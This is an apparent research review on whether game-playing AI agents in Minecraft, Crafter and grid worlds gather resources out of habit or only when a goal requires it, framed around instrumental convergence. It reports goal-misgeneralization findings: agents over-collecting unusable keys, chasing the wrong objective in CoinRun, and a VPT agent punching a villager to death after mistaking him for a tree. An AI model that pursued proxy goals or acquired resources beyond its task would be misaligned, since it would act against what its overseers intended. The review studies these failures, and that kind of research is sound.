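| Photorealistic worlds from Genie 3, a model that generates them | No | Demonstrations, mainly of finding places and objects |

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) reports headline success rates of 65 per cent for SIMA 2, 31 per cent for the original SIMA and 71 per cent for people. These figures come from the training games, so they do not measure transfer to new ones. The comparison with people also depends on time limits, some as short as three seconds, and people did better when the SIMA Team removed them.

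In each of the two measured games outside training, SIMA 2 beat the original agent by "over 10%", which presumably means percentage points. The original agent completed only two of the 50 Minecraft tasks, collecting dirt and fighting spiders. These may have been the easiest because neither usually takes much searching. SIMA 2 completed 26, but this count does not measure how reliably it completed them.

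The SIMA Team also recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. On their first attempts at a subset of the tasks, they succeeded about 32 per cent of the time in ASKA and 19 per cent in Minecraft. The team warns against comparing these rates directly with the agents' because people more often ran out of time, while agents more often failed because they explored badly. This suggests that, when gathering, an agent may have more trouble finding a resource than collecting one in front of it.

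Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, considered SIMA 2 an interesting result. He noted in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* that earlier attempts to train systems to play several games had not succeeded, and he called playing in real time from images alone "hard mode".

### How much of this is gathering

Resource gathering is one of the eight task categories the SIMA Team plotted, with examples such as picking berries, mining limestone and gathering wood. The chart covers only the training games and has no printed values. SIMA 2 improved on the original SIMA in this category, but the team says the agent still has room to improve here and in combat. The agent came close to human performance in handling objects and interacting with its surroundings.

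The team did not publish the same breakdown for ASKA or Minecraft. It reports that SIMA 2 could harvest coal, cobblestone and logs in Minecraft, but does not give a success rate for each. These examples show that some gathering carried over to a new game, but not how reliably.

Google DeepMind's public announcement of *SIMA 2* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the agent applies its understanding of "mining" in one game to "harvesting" in another, and that this ability brings its performance closer to a human player's. The announcement doesn't measure this transfer, and its comparison with people comes from the training games. A direct test would be to train a second agent in the same way but without mining tasks, then compare how well the two harvest resources in ASKA.

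In later experiments in ASKA, the SIMA Team chose a fixed set of tasks, including gathering berries and picking up sticks, and used Gemini to score the agent's attempts. SIMA 2 at first succeeded on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training on its own attempts, it passed the success threshold on all of them. The agent could therefore learn these skills without human recordings from the game, but its training on other games was not enough for most of the tasks.

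### Other explanations for success

SIMA 2 might gather in a new game because it has a general gathering skill, but better recognition could explain much of its improvement over the original SIMA. The original learned its language from descriptions of play in its training games. In ASKA, it had trouble finding a campfire, although it had met campfires before. SIMA 2 described something in the distance as possibly a campfire, walked over and confirmed it. Both agents could presumably walk, so the difference more likely lies in recognising a campfire in a new art style. COPL's results show that better recognition alone can greatly improve an agent's success with new objects.

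Familiar controls would help too. Valheim, one of the training games, is a Viking survival game like ASKA, and the SIMA Team acknowledges that ASKA uses many of the same broad skills as the training games. An agent could learn to walk up to an object and follow the on-screen prompt without having any routine specific to gathering. In The Gunk, SIMA 2 inferred from the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" that it should hold down the left mouse button, and the same kind of inference would work equally well for opening a door.

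SIMA 2 also draws on knowledge from its language model, Gemini. Minecraft is so common online that Gemini's training data probably includes many explanations of how to get cobblestone. The SIMA Team chose Minecraft partly to see how far SIMA 2 could rely on such knowledge, and chose ASKA because it has been available only since June 2024. SIMA 2 outperformed its predecessor in both games, so knowledge of Minecraft cannot fully explain the improvement. But general knowledge, such as the fact that wood comes from trees, could still have helped in ASKA.

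Smaller studies also suggest that the language model helps agents handle unfamiliar instructions and object names. In *MineDreamer* (2024), a model draws an image of the next step for a Minecraft agent to follow. When the instruction "Collect dirt" was unfamiliar to that model, the agent still collected about 70 per cent as much dirt as usual. The paper attributes this partly to the model's knowledge of what dirt looks like. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a language-model agent outside crafting games and found that replacing object names with nouns absent from its training did not affect its performance.

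Gemini's knowledge is not enough to play these games, however. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2 per cent of automatically checked tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0 per cent. The original SIMA had learned to control games but lacked Gemini's knowledge, and it failed almost completely in Minecraft. SIMA 2 seems to need both, although it also differs from the original SIMA in its training data and methods. It may carry over a combination of recognising things, knowing what they are for and operating the controls, with no skill specific to gathering.

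### Able to collect, or inclined to

In all these tests, someone tells the agent what to do. Even an agent that could collect any resource on request might never collect one without being asked.

SIMA 2's training discourages extra activity. Some of its recordings include periods without action so that the agent learns to stay still once it has finished. Some tests limit how many actions it may take after completing a task, and the scoring in the later ASKA experiments accounts for unnecessary actions. In one demonstration, SIMA 2 and Gemini Pro gathered wood and stone before building a campfire, but they were following a diagram of the steps.

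A tendency to gather can also make transfer look better than it is. Jiang and Lu tested STEVE-1 on the same harvesting tasks. When told to collect dirt, it succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts, more often than COPL. When told to collect sand, it succeeded in only 11 per cent, and the reported share of correct items implies that it collected dirt in about 80 per cent. Jiang and Lu attribute this to a strong tendency to dig. That tendency depends on the goal, because STEVE-1 collected very little dirt when Lifshitz and colleagues told it to break a flower. It may have treated "collect sand" as an instruction to dig up whatever was nearest.

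## What decides when the gathering skill runs

STEVE-1 collects dirt and logs when told to, but it almost always fails when the instruction specifies only what to make from them. Lifshitz and colleagues tested this with two goals, building a tower and crafting wooden planks, and gave each instruction as a short video clip. When the agent received only the clip of the final goal, its success rate was close to zero on both. When it first received a clip about the material, dirt for the tower or logs for the planks, and then switched to the final goal's clip after a fixed number of steps, it succeeded 50 per cent of the time with the tower and 70 per cent with the planks.

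The improvement from this technique, called prompt chaining, means that the agent could already chop logs and turn them into planks. But a request for planks did not lead it to chop logs, so the researchers supplied that connection by choosing the order of the clips. They also controlled how much the agent gathered, because it kept collecting logs until the clip changed, even though one log is enough to make planks.

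More training improved the agent's skills but mostly did not teach it to gather materials unprompted. Its success with chained clips rose steadily as it trained on more recordings, but it continued to struggle with direct requests. After 60 million frames of training, however, it sometimes collected logs and then built a small tower when given only the tower clip. Lifshitz and colleagues think this is likely because the clip showed a tower made of logs. The agent may have treated the logs in the clip as a request for logs. Or it may have learned from the recordings that people chop trees before they build log towers, which would be a small case of unprompted gathering. Starting the agent with plenty of logs would help distinguish the two explanations, since an agent that gathers logs only to build the tower should start building at once.

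Language-model planners that use STEVE-1 as their low-level policy, as in *MineEvolve* (2026), take over the person's job of choosing the next short instruction.

### A planner that works backwards from the goal

A search program can also decide when the gathering skill runs. *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents Plan4MC, a Minecraft agent that learns its skills by reinforcement learning, without recordings of human play. It has three kinds of skill. A finding skill explores until a target is within range, then walks up to it. Manipulation skills, such as cutting a log or shearing a sheep, work on a target that is already close, and each has its own network. Crafting skills turn materials into an item with a single action.

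To connect the skills, the researchers had ChatGPT describe each one in a fixed format that lists what the skill uses up, what it needs but does not use up, and what it produces. A stone pickaxe, for example, uses up cobblestone and sticks, but the crafting table only has to be nearby. The researchers checked the 55 descriptions against a Minecraft database and corrected six mistakes. Together, the descriptions form a graph like a tech tree, with quantities on the arrows and extra nodes for conditions such as standing near a table.

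Like the linked programs in CODE-SHARP, the search starts at the goal and moves backwards to whatever is missing. Once a skill has everything it needs, the program adds it to a plan and updates its count of the agent's belongings. For an agent that already has a wooden pickaxe and wants a stone one, these rules give the following plan:

| What the stone pickaxe needs | Skills added to the plan | Steps |
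|---|---|---|
| A table nearby | Find a tree, cut a log, make planks, make a table, place it | 5 |
| Two sticks | Find a tree, cut a log, make planks, make sticks | 4 |
| Three pieces of cobblestone | Find stone and mine it, three times | 6 |
| The pickaxe itself | Craft it | 1 |

The 16-step total matches the length Yuan and colleagues report for this task and includes two logs. The plan for a wooden pickaxe from nothing has 13 steps and includes three logs. The plan for beef has two steps, finding a cow and killing it, and includes no wood.

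The agent carries out only the first skill in the plan. The program then checks the inventory again and makes a new plan, so if the agent fails to cut a log, it tries again.

Yuan and colleagues tested Plan4MC on 40 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The average plan had 25 steps and the longest had 121. The table gives average success rates, in percent, for the full system and several altered versions. The researchers made the iron tasks easier by making blocks break ten times faster and supplying some of the tools.

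| Version | Wooden items | Stone items | Iron items | Animal products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Plan4MC | 41.7 | 29.3 | 26.7 | 32.0 |
| ChatGPT chooses each skill | 26.0 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 24.7 |
| One plan, never revised | 18.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| No finding skill | 18.7 | 9.7 | 24.3 | 17.0 |
| One network per task | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 17.1 |

The first three versions use the same skill networks, but success on iron items fell from 26.7 to 3.0 per cent when ChatGPT rather than the search program chose the skills during play. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT making more mistakes in long plans. The gap was much smaller on the animal tasks, most of which take fewer than ten steps.

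The version with one network per task is the closest test of whether a policy will gather unprompted. Yuan and colleagues trained MineDojo's agent on each task separately for seven million steps, and carried out the crafting actions for it whenever it had the materials. The agent only had to gather them, but it almost never succeeded on the wooden items. This is weak evidence that it wouldn't gather unprompted, however. Baker and colleagues found that random exploration hardly ever yields a log, so the agent may never have learned that logs lead to reward.

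### One way of searching for everything

The finding skill is the closest thing in Plan4MC to a single search routine for all goals. It uses one network to pick the next place to go, based on where the agent has been, and a second to move the agent there. In training, the first network receives a reward of one for each new 10-by-10-block area the agent enters, so it learns to explore new areas. Because this network never receives the name of the target, the agent explores the same way for a tree, a cow or a patch of stone until a sensor in the game detects the target.

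This shared skill is more general than gathering wood because it serves different resources as well as different goals. Yuan and colleagues list as a limitation that the skill does not take the target into account. If it did, an agent searching for a tree could head for a forest.

Without the finding skill, each manipulation network had to search for its target as well as work on it. The success rate of the log-cutting skill fell from 33 to 5 per cent. Results on the iron items hardly changed because plans for mining iron ore contain no finding step. Yuan and colleagues write that removing the skill hurt performance on every task, but in their own results the success rate was higher without it on three of the ten iron tasks. Each difference was only two attempts out of 30, so these are probably due to chance.

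The need to search can affect success more than the length of the recipe. Plan4MC made a stick in 30 per cent of attempts and a wooden pickaxe in 53 per cent, although the stick takes four steps and the pickaxe 13. The stick task began on the plains, where the nearest tree is usually more than 20 blocks away, while the pickaxe task began in a forest.

### A fixed list on the way to diamonds

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, a stronger Minecraft agent with a much simpler controller. The agent trains on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game. It first learns a world model, a network that predicts future video frames from past frames and the player's actions. Next, it learns to imitate the players on 20 labelled tasks, with the current task as an input. Finally, it improves by reinforcement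 learning inside the world model, using predicted video and rewards.

Five of the 20 tasks involve mining a material, eight involve crafting an item, four involve placing or opening a table or furnace, and three involve using a pickaxe. They include mining a log, making each pickaxe and mining a diamond. Each task has its own reward, so the agent has practised gathering logs as a goal in itself.

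In the test, the agent starts with nothing in a random world and has an hour to get a diamond. It doesn't receive "mine a diamond" as its task from the start. A list of 25 prompts leads it there, with a count for each:

| Stage | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 10 logs, 20 planks, make and place a table, 4 sticks, wooden pickaxe, use it |
| Stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone, 4 planks, make and place a table, 4 sticks, stone pickaxe, use it |
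| Iron pickaxe | 3 iron ore, 8 cobblestone, 4 planks, make and place a table, furnace, 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks, iron pickaxe, use it |
| Diamond | Diamonds, without limit |

Hafner and colleagues do not say who wrote the list or exactly what triggers the move from one prompt to the next. They list the automatic discovery of goals that break up long tasks as future work, so the agent evidently did not work out the sequence itself. The sequence is also fixed regardless of the starting inventory, whereas Plan4MC's program would reduce the number of logs to gather if the agent already had some.

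The list includes more wood than the recipes need. If the counts refer to items, the 28 planks on the list take seven logs, but the agent has to collect ten. A player who carried one table along instead of making three would need about three logs, not counting fuel for the furnace. Dreamer 4 would be following its prompt when it chopped the ninth and tenth logs, though an observer might mistake this for a habit. The extra logs and tables probably make the run more robust, since the agent may lose or leave behind what it made.

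Some of the order is also in the policy. Hafner and colleagues also tested versions with no task input and therefore no prompts. The table compares one of them with the prompted version and the full agent. All three build on the same kind of world model, but only the full agent had the final stage of reinforcement learning. The figures are percentages of 1,000 attempts.

| Item obtained | Imitation, no prompts | Imitation, with prompts | Full Dreamer 4 |
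|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 92.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 77.3 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 38.4 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.1 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

With no prompts, the imitator still gathered wood, made a wooden pickaxe and went on to a stone one in 38.4 per cent of attempts. It had copied the usual order of play from recordings in which people completed one of the 20 tasks, so its gathering wasn't spontaneous. The same is true of VPT, which also had no goal. The result shows that imitation can teach a policy a good part of the recipe's order without anyone naming the steps.

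The full agent also fills in some short gaps in the prompt list by itself. The list has no prompt to place the furnace, although the agent trained on that as a separate task, and no prompt to fuel it. After making a furnace, the agent receives the prompt for iron ingots, so it has to place and fuel the furnace without being prompted. It made a furnace in 58.1 per cent of attempts and obtained an ingot in 39.5 per cent, so it often managed both steps.

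Longer gaps would be much harder to learn from reward. Dreamer 4 discounts future reward by a factor of 0.997 per time step, at 20 time steps a second. A reward ten seconds away keeps about 55 per cent of its value (0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55), and one a minute away keeps less than 3 per cent. Its successful runs took about 20 minutes to reach a diamond, so it could hardly have learned to chop the first tree from the diamond's reward. Its context also covers only the last 9.6 seconds of video, so it is useful to track the current step of the task outside the network.

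A fairer test of the policy would use a nearer goal. An experimenter could start the trained agent with an empty inventory, give it the single prompt "craft a wooden pickaxe", and see whether it goes to a tree. The comparison above removes the goal altogether, so it doesn't test this.

### Learning which goal to set

In PTGM, introduced in *Pre-Training Goal-Based Models for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024), the controller learns from reward. The low-level policy, like STEVE-1's, tries to reach whatever a short clip shows. There are too many possible clips for a controller to explore, so the researchers sorted clips from human play into 100 groups of similar ones and kept the most central clip in each as a goal. The controller picks one of these 100 goals, the low-level policy pursues it for 100 steps (five seconds), and the controller picks again.

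A second network, the goal prior, learns from the recordings which goal a human player would probably pursue next. The controller then learns to maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( Rₜ − α · KL(p ‖ π) ) ]

where Rₜ is the reward collected while the low-level policy pursued the controller's choice at turn t. The term KL(p ‖ π) measures how far the controller's probabilities π depart from the prior's probabilities p, and α, set to 0.05 in Minecraft, determines how much that matters. The controller can depart from human habits when this brings enough reward.

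After about a million training steps, PTGM did well on all five of its Minecraft tasks, which none of the methods compared with it did. STEVE-1, which received a written instruction for each task, was good at cutting trees but did not do well on the other four. Setting the right goals in the right order therefore produced better results with much the same low-level skills.

The experiment does not show that a controller can learn to call wood-gathering for several different ends. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate controller for each task and gave the agent the tools it needed:

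| Task | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|
| Get a log on the plains | Nothing |
| Fill a bucket with water | Bucket |
| Mine cobblestone | Wooden pickaxe |
| Mine iron ore | Stone pickaxe |
| Fight a spider | Diamond sword |

Because the agent was given a pickaxe, it could mine cobblestone without first fetching wood, so only the controller whose goal was a log needed wood.

The 100 goals also do not correspond neatly to resources. When given a clip of someone attacking a sheep, the low-level policy killed a chicken placed in front of it in 94 per cent of trials. When given a clip of someone building a house, it collected wool in 44 per cent, because placing blocks and shearing sheep both use the right mouse button. If a controller did use the same goal as a step towards several items, the shared behaviour might be as broad as "strike whatever is ahead".

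Yuan and colleagues tested a variant in which the controller started as a copy of the goal prior. It learned the log task better than the standard controller, which starts with no bias toward any of the 100 goals, but did worse on the other Minecraft tasks. Chopping trees is the most frequent behaviour in the recordings, so the copy was strongly biased toward it from the start and explored other goals too little.

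How the low-level policy was trained may also help explain why STEVE-1 failed at direct requests. In PTGM's version, hindsight relabelling gives each action a goal that the player reached at most 200 steps (ten seconds of play) later. If a player chops a tree and makes planks a minute later, the chopping is never labelled with planks as its goal. If STEVE-1's goals were similarly close in time, its training would have contained few examples of gathering for a later purpose.

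### Moving the whole recipe into the low-level policy

In *HERAKLES*, Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025) trained a Crafter agent that uses one controller for many goals. The controller, a seven-billion-parameter language model, receives a text description of the scene, while the low-level policy, a two-million-parameter network, receives the image. They removed the monsters and trained the agent on ten goals, such as collecting wood, placing a table and making a wooden pickaxe.

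At first the controller can choose only elementary actions, such as a single step. Its menu grows as the small network learns. At each decision, goal g joins the menu with probability

p = max(C(s, g), ε)

where C(s, g) is an estimate of how likely the small network is to achieve g from the current state s, and ε leaves a little room for trying goals it has not mastered. A goal that the network can reliably reach from where it stands will almost always be available.

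Suppose the controller has to place a table and has learned to call "collect wood". It calls that skill twice and then places the table. The small network learns from each call separately, as an example of collecting wood, and also from the complete sequence of movements and actions, labelled "place table". Carta and colleagues call this second kind of training skill compilation. After enough of this training, the controller can call "place table" as one skill, and the small network fetches the wood by itself. The same process can then turn the longer recipe for a wooden pickaxe into a single call.

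The table compares HERAKLES with a language model that trained in a similar way but could choose only elementary actions. Success rates are percentages, averaged over four runs.

| Goal | In training? | HERAKLES | Elementary actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | Yes | 100 | 91 |
| Place a table | Yes | 100 | 5 |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | Yes | 93 | 0 |
| Collect four pieces of wood | No | 100 | 7 |
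| Make a wooden sword | No | 69 | 1 |

A language model has probably learned that a pickaxe needs wood, but this information was of little use until the model could call larger skills instead of planning every step and turn.

Like the pickaxe, the wooden sword needs a table and more wood, and only the final action differs. HERAKLES had never practised making the sword and succeeded 69 per cent of the time, though with a large spread. Its one controller thus obtained wood for a table, a pickaxe and a sword, which no PTGM controller had to do, and in that sense it learned to have wood gathered for several final goals.

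The success rates do not show which skills the controller called to reach these goals. It may have called "collect wood" for each goal, or it may have called "place table" and relied on the small network to find the wood. In the second case, the controller would not have needed to call "collect wood" until the table was placed. A log of its calls would distinguish the two cases and show how the calls changed during compilation.

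### The low-level policy's own tendency

Plan4MC as a whole gathers logs without being told to when its goal is a pickaxe, but not when its goal is beef. Its planner works out the means to each goal, as Bostrom's argument assumes an agent will, using a short search program and a graph that people checked by hand. The log-cutting network never receives the final goal and runs only when the planner calls it.

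Even if that network were excellent at cutting logs, this would not be evidence of a learned tendency to acquire means. If the graph wrongly listed planks as an ingredient of beef, Plan4MC would visit a tree before its hunt with no change to any network. A weak planner can also make a system with good gathering skills appear not to seek materials, as ChatGPT's results on the iron items suggest. The same caution applies to Dreamer 4's ten logs and to the pile of logs STEVE-1 collected before the clip changed.

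To learn about the low-level policy, an experimenter has to remove the controller and give the policy the final goal directly. STEVE-1 did this with its direct requests, and apart from the log tower, the agent showed almost no sign of gathering what it needed. This kind of failure could mean either that the agent does not tend to gather materials for a goal or that it cannot carry out such a long task.

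HERAKLES would be a better subject for the test because compilation is meant to train the small network to carry out the whole recipe. An experimenter could give that network the goal of placing a table, with and without wood in the inventory. A network that had memorised the usual sequence of actions would send the agent to a tree both times. Carta and colleagues choose goals partly by the agent's current state, and they note that placing a table is much easier for an agent that already has wood. If training often included such starts, the network could have learned when to skip the tree.

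## Gathering when the goal does not require it

A test for habit removes the need for wood, either by choosing a goal whose recipe has none or by supplying enough at the start. In the grid world of Andreas and colleagues, an agent that gathers as needed and one that gathers out of habit would then behave differently:

| Goal and starting inventory | Agent that gathers as needed | Agent that gathers out of habit |
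|---|---|---|
| Plank, nothing | Fetches wood | Fetches wood |
| Plank, one piece of wood | Goes straight to the toolshed | Fetches more wood first |
| Rope, nothing | Goes straight to the grass | Fetches wood first |

An agent could pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, it might learn that rope needs no wood but still gather a second piece of wood for a plank when it already has one, because it never started an episode with wood in its inventory during training.

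### The same test in animals

Psychologists use a similar test, called outcome devaluation, to find out whether an animal acts to get a particular result. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and counts how often it presses the lever. A rat that presses to get the food will press less, while one that presses out of habit will carry on. The lever delivers no food during the test, so the rat can't learn from new experience that pressing is no longer worthwhile.

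In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats with 16 training sessions pressed a lever less after devaluation, but rats with 31 sessions did not. Rats with two or eight sessions also kept pressing, although they had hardly had time to form a habit. When given a choice between the familiar lever and a new one, the heavily trained rats preferred the familiar lever, while the briefly trained rats did not distinguish between the two.

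Long practice does not always produce a habit. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) rewarded rats according to how many times they pressed a lever. After extended training, the rats' pressing still depended on the value of the reward. An agent's thousands of trips to trees are therefore not in themselves evidence of a habit.

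The result with briefly trained rats suggests a control for crafting agents. An agent that collects wood it does not need may simply collect whatever is within reach, so the experimenter should also place a useless material nearby, such as flowers. If training episodes always started with an empty inventory, the agent might behave oddly just because starting with three logs is unfamiliar, so some test episodes should start with three useless items instead. The experimenter also has to keep the network's parameters fixed so that the agent cannot learn during the test.

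### Keys that open nothing

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment with keys and chests that Ngo and colleagues cite. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. It earns a reward only for opening locked chests, and opening each one uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes reversed that ratio.

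In the test mazes, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which show what it is carrying, while chests remained closed.

The numbers of keys and chests in training help explain why. Suppose a training maze has three keys and six chests. Every key opens a chest, so the agent should collect all three. An agent that collects every key and visits chests along the way earns about as much reward as one that compares the number of keys with the number of chests left. In a test maze with six keys and three chests, an agent following the simpler rule goes after three keys it can't use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned this rule because picking up keys happens more often than opening chests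 and still correlates with reward.

This is the kind of habitual gathering in which the agent already has enough. But the agent had only one goal and no goal input, so the experiment does not show that an agent would collect keys for a goal that does not require them.

It also does not show that the agent came to value keys in the sense Ngo and colleagues mean. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible, but they acknowledge that other objectives might explain the behaviour in their experiments. In their experiments with the platform game CoinRun, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. Its critic, the part of the network that predicts reward, gave the highest values to positions next to that wall. When the experimenters let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right in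 all 114 cases where it got there. The agent did not stay where its critic predicted the most reward, so over-collecting keys need not mean that any part of the network assigns a high value to having them.

An agent can also adjust only partly when a need disappears. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents collect apples in a grid world with monsters and can pick up shields for protection. A collision with a shielded agent destroys both the monster and the shield, so the monsters can run out in a long episode. One agent trained on 25-step episodes and another on 200-step episodes. In 200-step tests, the 25-step agent collected more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agent. It shifted somewhat from shields to apples, presumably once the monsters had gone, but not as far as the 200-step agent. A third agent, trained on 100-step episodes, had encountered situations without monsters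 and behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent.

### How often training has to remove the need

Episodes in which collecting more is a mistake can discourage over-collection, but training may include too few of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a general result: if the best policies for the wrong objective lose reward in only a small enough share of training episodes, a policy that pursues that objective in every episode can still earn very close to the best possible average reward. Training that stops at a near-optimal average may therefore produce such a policy.

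For a wood-gathering habit, the average loss is roughly

α × L

where α is the share of episodes in which the agent does not need wood, and L is the average reward it loses in them by fetching some. Two of the ten crafting goals of Andreas and colleagues, rope and cloth, need no wood, so α is 0.2 if all goals are equally common. With their discount rate of 0.9, a detour of ten steps loses about 65 per cent of the reward. The habit would then cost about 13 per cent of the average reward, assuming that the agent earns about the same on every goal. With Langosco and colleagues' rate of 0.999, the same detour loses 1 per cent, and the habit would cost only 0.2 per cent. An agent could have that habit and still look almost perfectly trained.

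Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a new version of the keys-and-chests maze to find out what share of training mazes must have plenty of keys for agents not to over-collect them. Most training mazes had three keys and ten chests, and the rest had ten keys and three chests. The agent could open at most three chests in either kind. With ordinary training, in which the mix stays fixed, the necessary share was about 10 per cent. It varies between tasks. In a maze where a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, putting the cheese elsewhere in about 1 per cent of mazes was enough to stop the agent from going to the dish instead. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

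Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing the training mazes by regret, which is the best reward possible in a maze minus the reward the agent gets. An agent that wastes time on surplus keys has high regret in mazes with many keys, so it practises in those mazes more often. When a program calculated the best possible reward exactly, the most flexible version of this method prevented over-collection even when only one in 100,000 mazes in the original mix had many keys. When the method had to estimate the best reward from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training. With only three chests in the maze, the agent seldom did well by chance, so the estimates of the best reward were too low to reveal the wasted effort.

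### VPT's first four logs

The keys-and-chests agents are small networks trained on one simple task. In Minecraft, the closest evidence about habit comes from a version of VPT. It was first trained to imitate online videos, then trained for more than 230,000 hours of game time with rewards for progress towards a diamond pickaxe. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretability in Action* that it plays very consistently. At the start of an episode, it goes to the nearest tree, chops four logs and begins crafting. It makes an iron pickaxe in about 80 per cent of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2 per cent.

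The four logs make 16 planks, and the agent needs 11 for one crafting table and all the wooden parts of the wooden, stone, iron and diamond pickaxes. It also needs fuel to smelt iron, and can use wood for that. A sensible player with this goal might also chop four logs at the start, so this behavior can't show whether the agent would stop chopping if it didn't need the logs.

Jucys and colleagues therefore gave the agent an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. Mining the ore earns 20 times as much reward as chopping the tree. The agent chose the tree in the first run and the ore in the second. Two runs are far too few to establish a preference, and choosing the tree was not clearly a mistake, because the agent could still use wood to make the sticks and crafting table needed for a diamond pickaxe. The 20-to-1 ratio also implies that logs themselves earned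 some reward. A better test would also supply the sticks and table, and use an agent that had not been rewarded for logs in training.

In another experiment, the agent started with enough logs for a crafting table. On the first try, it ran around, opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to look for trees. Jucys and colleagues were not recording, and the agent did not do this again until more than 500 episodes later. In most of the other episodes, it crafted with the logs it had and continued the task.

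This is close to a devaluation test, and the usual result suggests that the agent's early trip to a tree depends on what it is carrying. Episodes with dropped logs made up well under 1 per cent of the total. Jucys and colleagues suggest that dropping the logs returned the agent to a familiar situation, so the cause may have been the unusual start rather than a habit of chopping trees. They advise treating such observations "as anecdotes and not as proof of some mechanism of behavior".

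The result does not show whether the agent chopped more wood than it needed later in those episodes. Counting its logs would help, as would starting it directly in front of a tree when it already has enough wood. In ordinary play, the agent's probability of attacking a tree right in front of it is often above 99.99 per cent. If the probability stayed that high when the agent was carrying plenty of logs, seeing a tree might be enough to trigger chopping. The agent's memory covers only about six seconds, so it would have to tell that it had enough wood mainly from what it could see or had just seen.

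### Mistaking something else for wood

An agent can also attack the wrong target because it misidentifies what it sees. Jucys and colleagues replaced the trunk of a tree with a villager in brown clothes, under green leaves, and used invisible barriers to keep the villager still. In roughly 30 per cent of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. When villagers stood under leaves in an ordinary village, the agent sometimes attacked them, but they ran away and it soon stopped.

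Jucys and colleagues conclude that the agent mistook the villager for a tree trunk. That could explain the attack even if the agent has no habit of collecting unnecessary wood, since it needs wood early on to make a diamond pickaxe. To test for such a habit, the experiment could be repeated with enough logs already in the agent's inventory. An agent that attacks only to get wood it needs should then leave the villager alone, even if it still mistakes him for a tree.

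In one episode, the agent attacked the villager and then opened its inventory, as it normally does after attacking a tree, even though the inventory was empty. It may have been following a fixed routine regardless of the result. But opening the inventory is also a reasonable way to check for logs, and one episode is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

In a further experiment, Jucys and colleagues recorded the activity of one early layer of the network when the agent was in front of a tree and when it was in an open field. They then added three times the difference to the same layer while the agent played, and the agent kept punching the air even with no trees around. When they subtracted the difference instead, the agent did not punch a tree right in front of it. Activity associated with seeing a tree can thus turn chopping on or off. The added activity also left the agent unable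 to complete tasks it could do before, so the change was not specific to chopping. Repeating the experiment with full and empty inventories would show whether the need for wood affects the same activity.

STEVE-1 makes similar mistakes. When Jucys and colleagues told it to chop trees in a village, it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. In this case the instruction did call for gathering, and the agent only got the target wrong.

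### A fixed opening from a single goal

All these experiments used one trained copy of VPT, which Jucys and colleagues compare to studying a single rat in a biology laboratory. A copy trained from different random starting parameters might do equally well in normal play but behave differently in front of the villager.

A more basic limitation is that every episode of reward training had the same final goal, a diamond pickaxe, which always requires wood. The agent could have learned its fixed opening from that goal alone or from the online videos, so we cannot conclude from its behaviour that practising many different goals produces a general habit of gathering.

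Retraining the agent for a goal that does not require wood would at least show how easily its opening changes. One informal attempt rewarded VPT for exploring and staying alive, and penalised damage and death. The agent became better at crossing terrain and avoiding monsters, but without a count of the logs it chopped, we cannot tell whether it kept its old opening. In a separate attempt to teach it to make an iron sword, the agent either kept its old behaviour or wandered at random. An iron sword also requires wood, so chopping trees would have been appropriate anyway.

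### What STEVE-1 does when it ignores its goal

STEVE-1 is better suited to testing habits across goals because it can follow many instructions, most of which do not require wood. Without classifier-free guidance, it often falls back on its default behaviour. If that default were to gather wood, it should collect a lot of it without guidance.

STEVE-1's default behaviour looks much more like wandering than gathering, even when the instruction it ignores is to get wood. Lifshitz and colleagues found that with the best guidance setting, STEVE-1 collected 15 times as much wood, 7.5 times as much dirt and 23 times as many seeds as without guidance, but travelled only 1.7 times as far. These figures fit their description of VPT's default behaviour as "running around and exploring".

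Instructions unrelated to wood provide a more direct test. Lifshitz and colleagues gave STEVE-1 11 short goals and counted the logs it collected under each one. When the goal had nothing to do with wood, such as breaking a flower, it collected fewer logs than a version of VPT with no goal. The numbers are rough, since each instruction was run for ten episodes of two and a half minutes, but a strong wood-gathering habit would have produced the opposite result.

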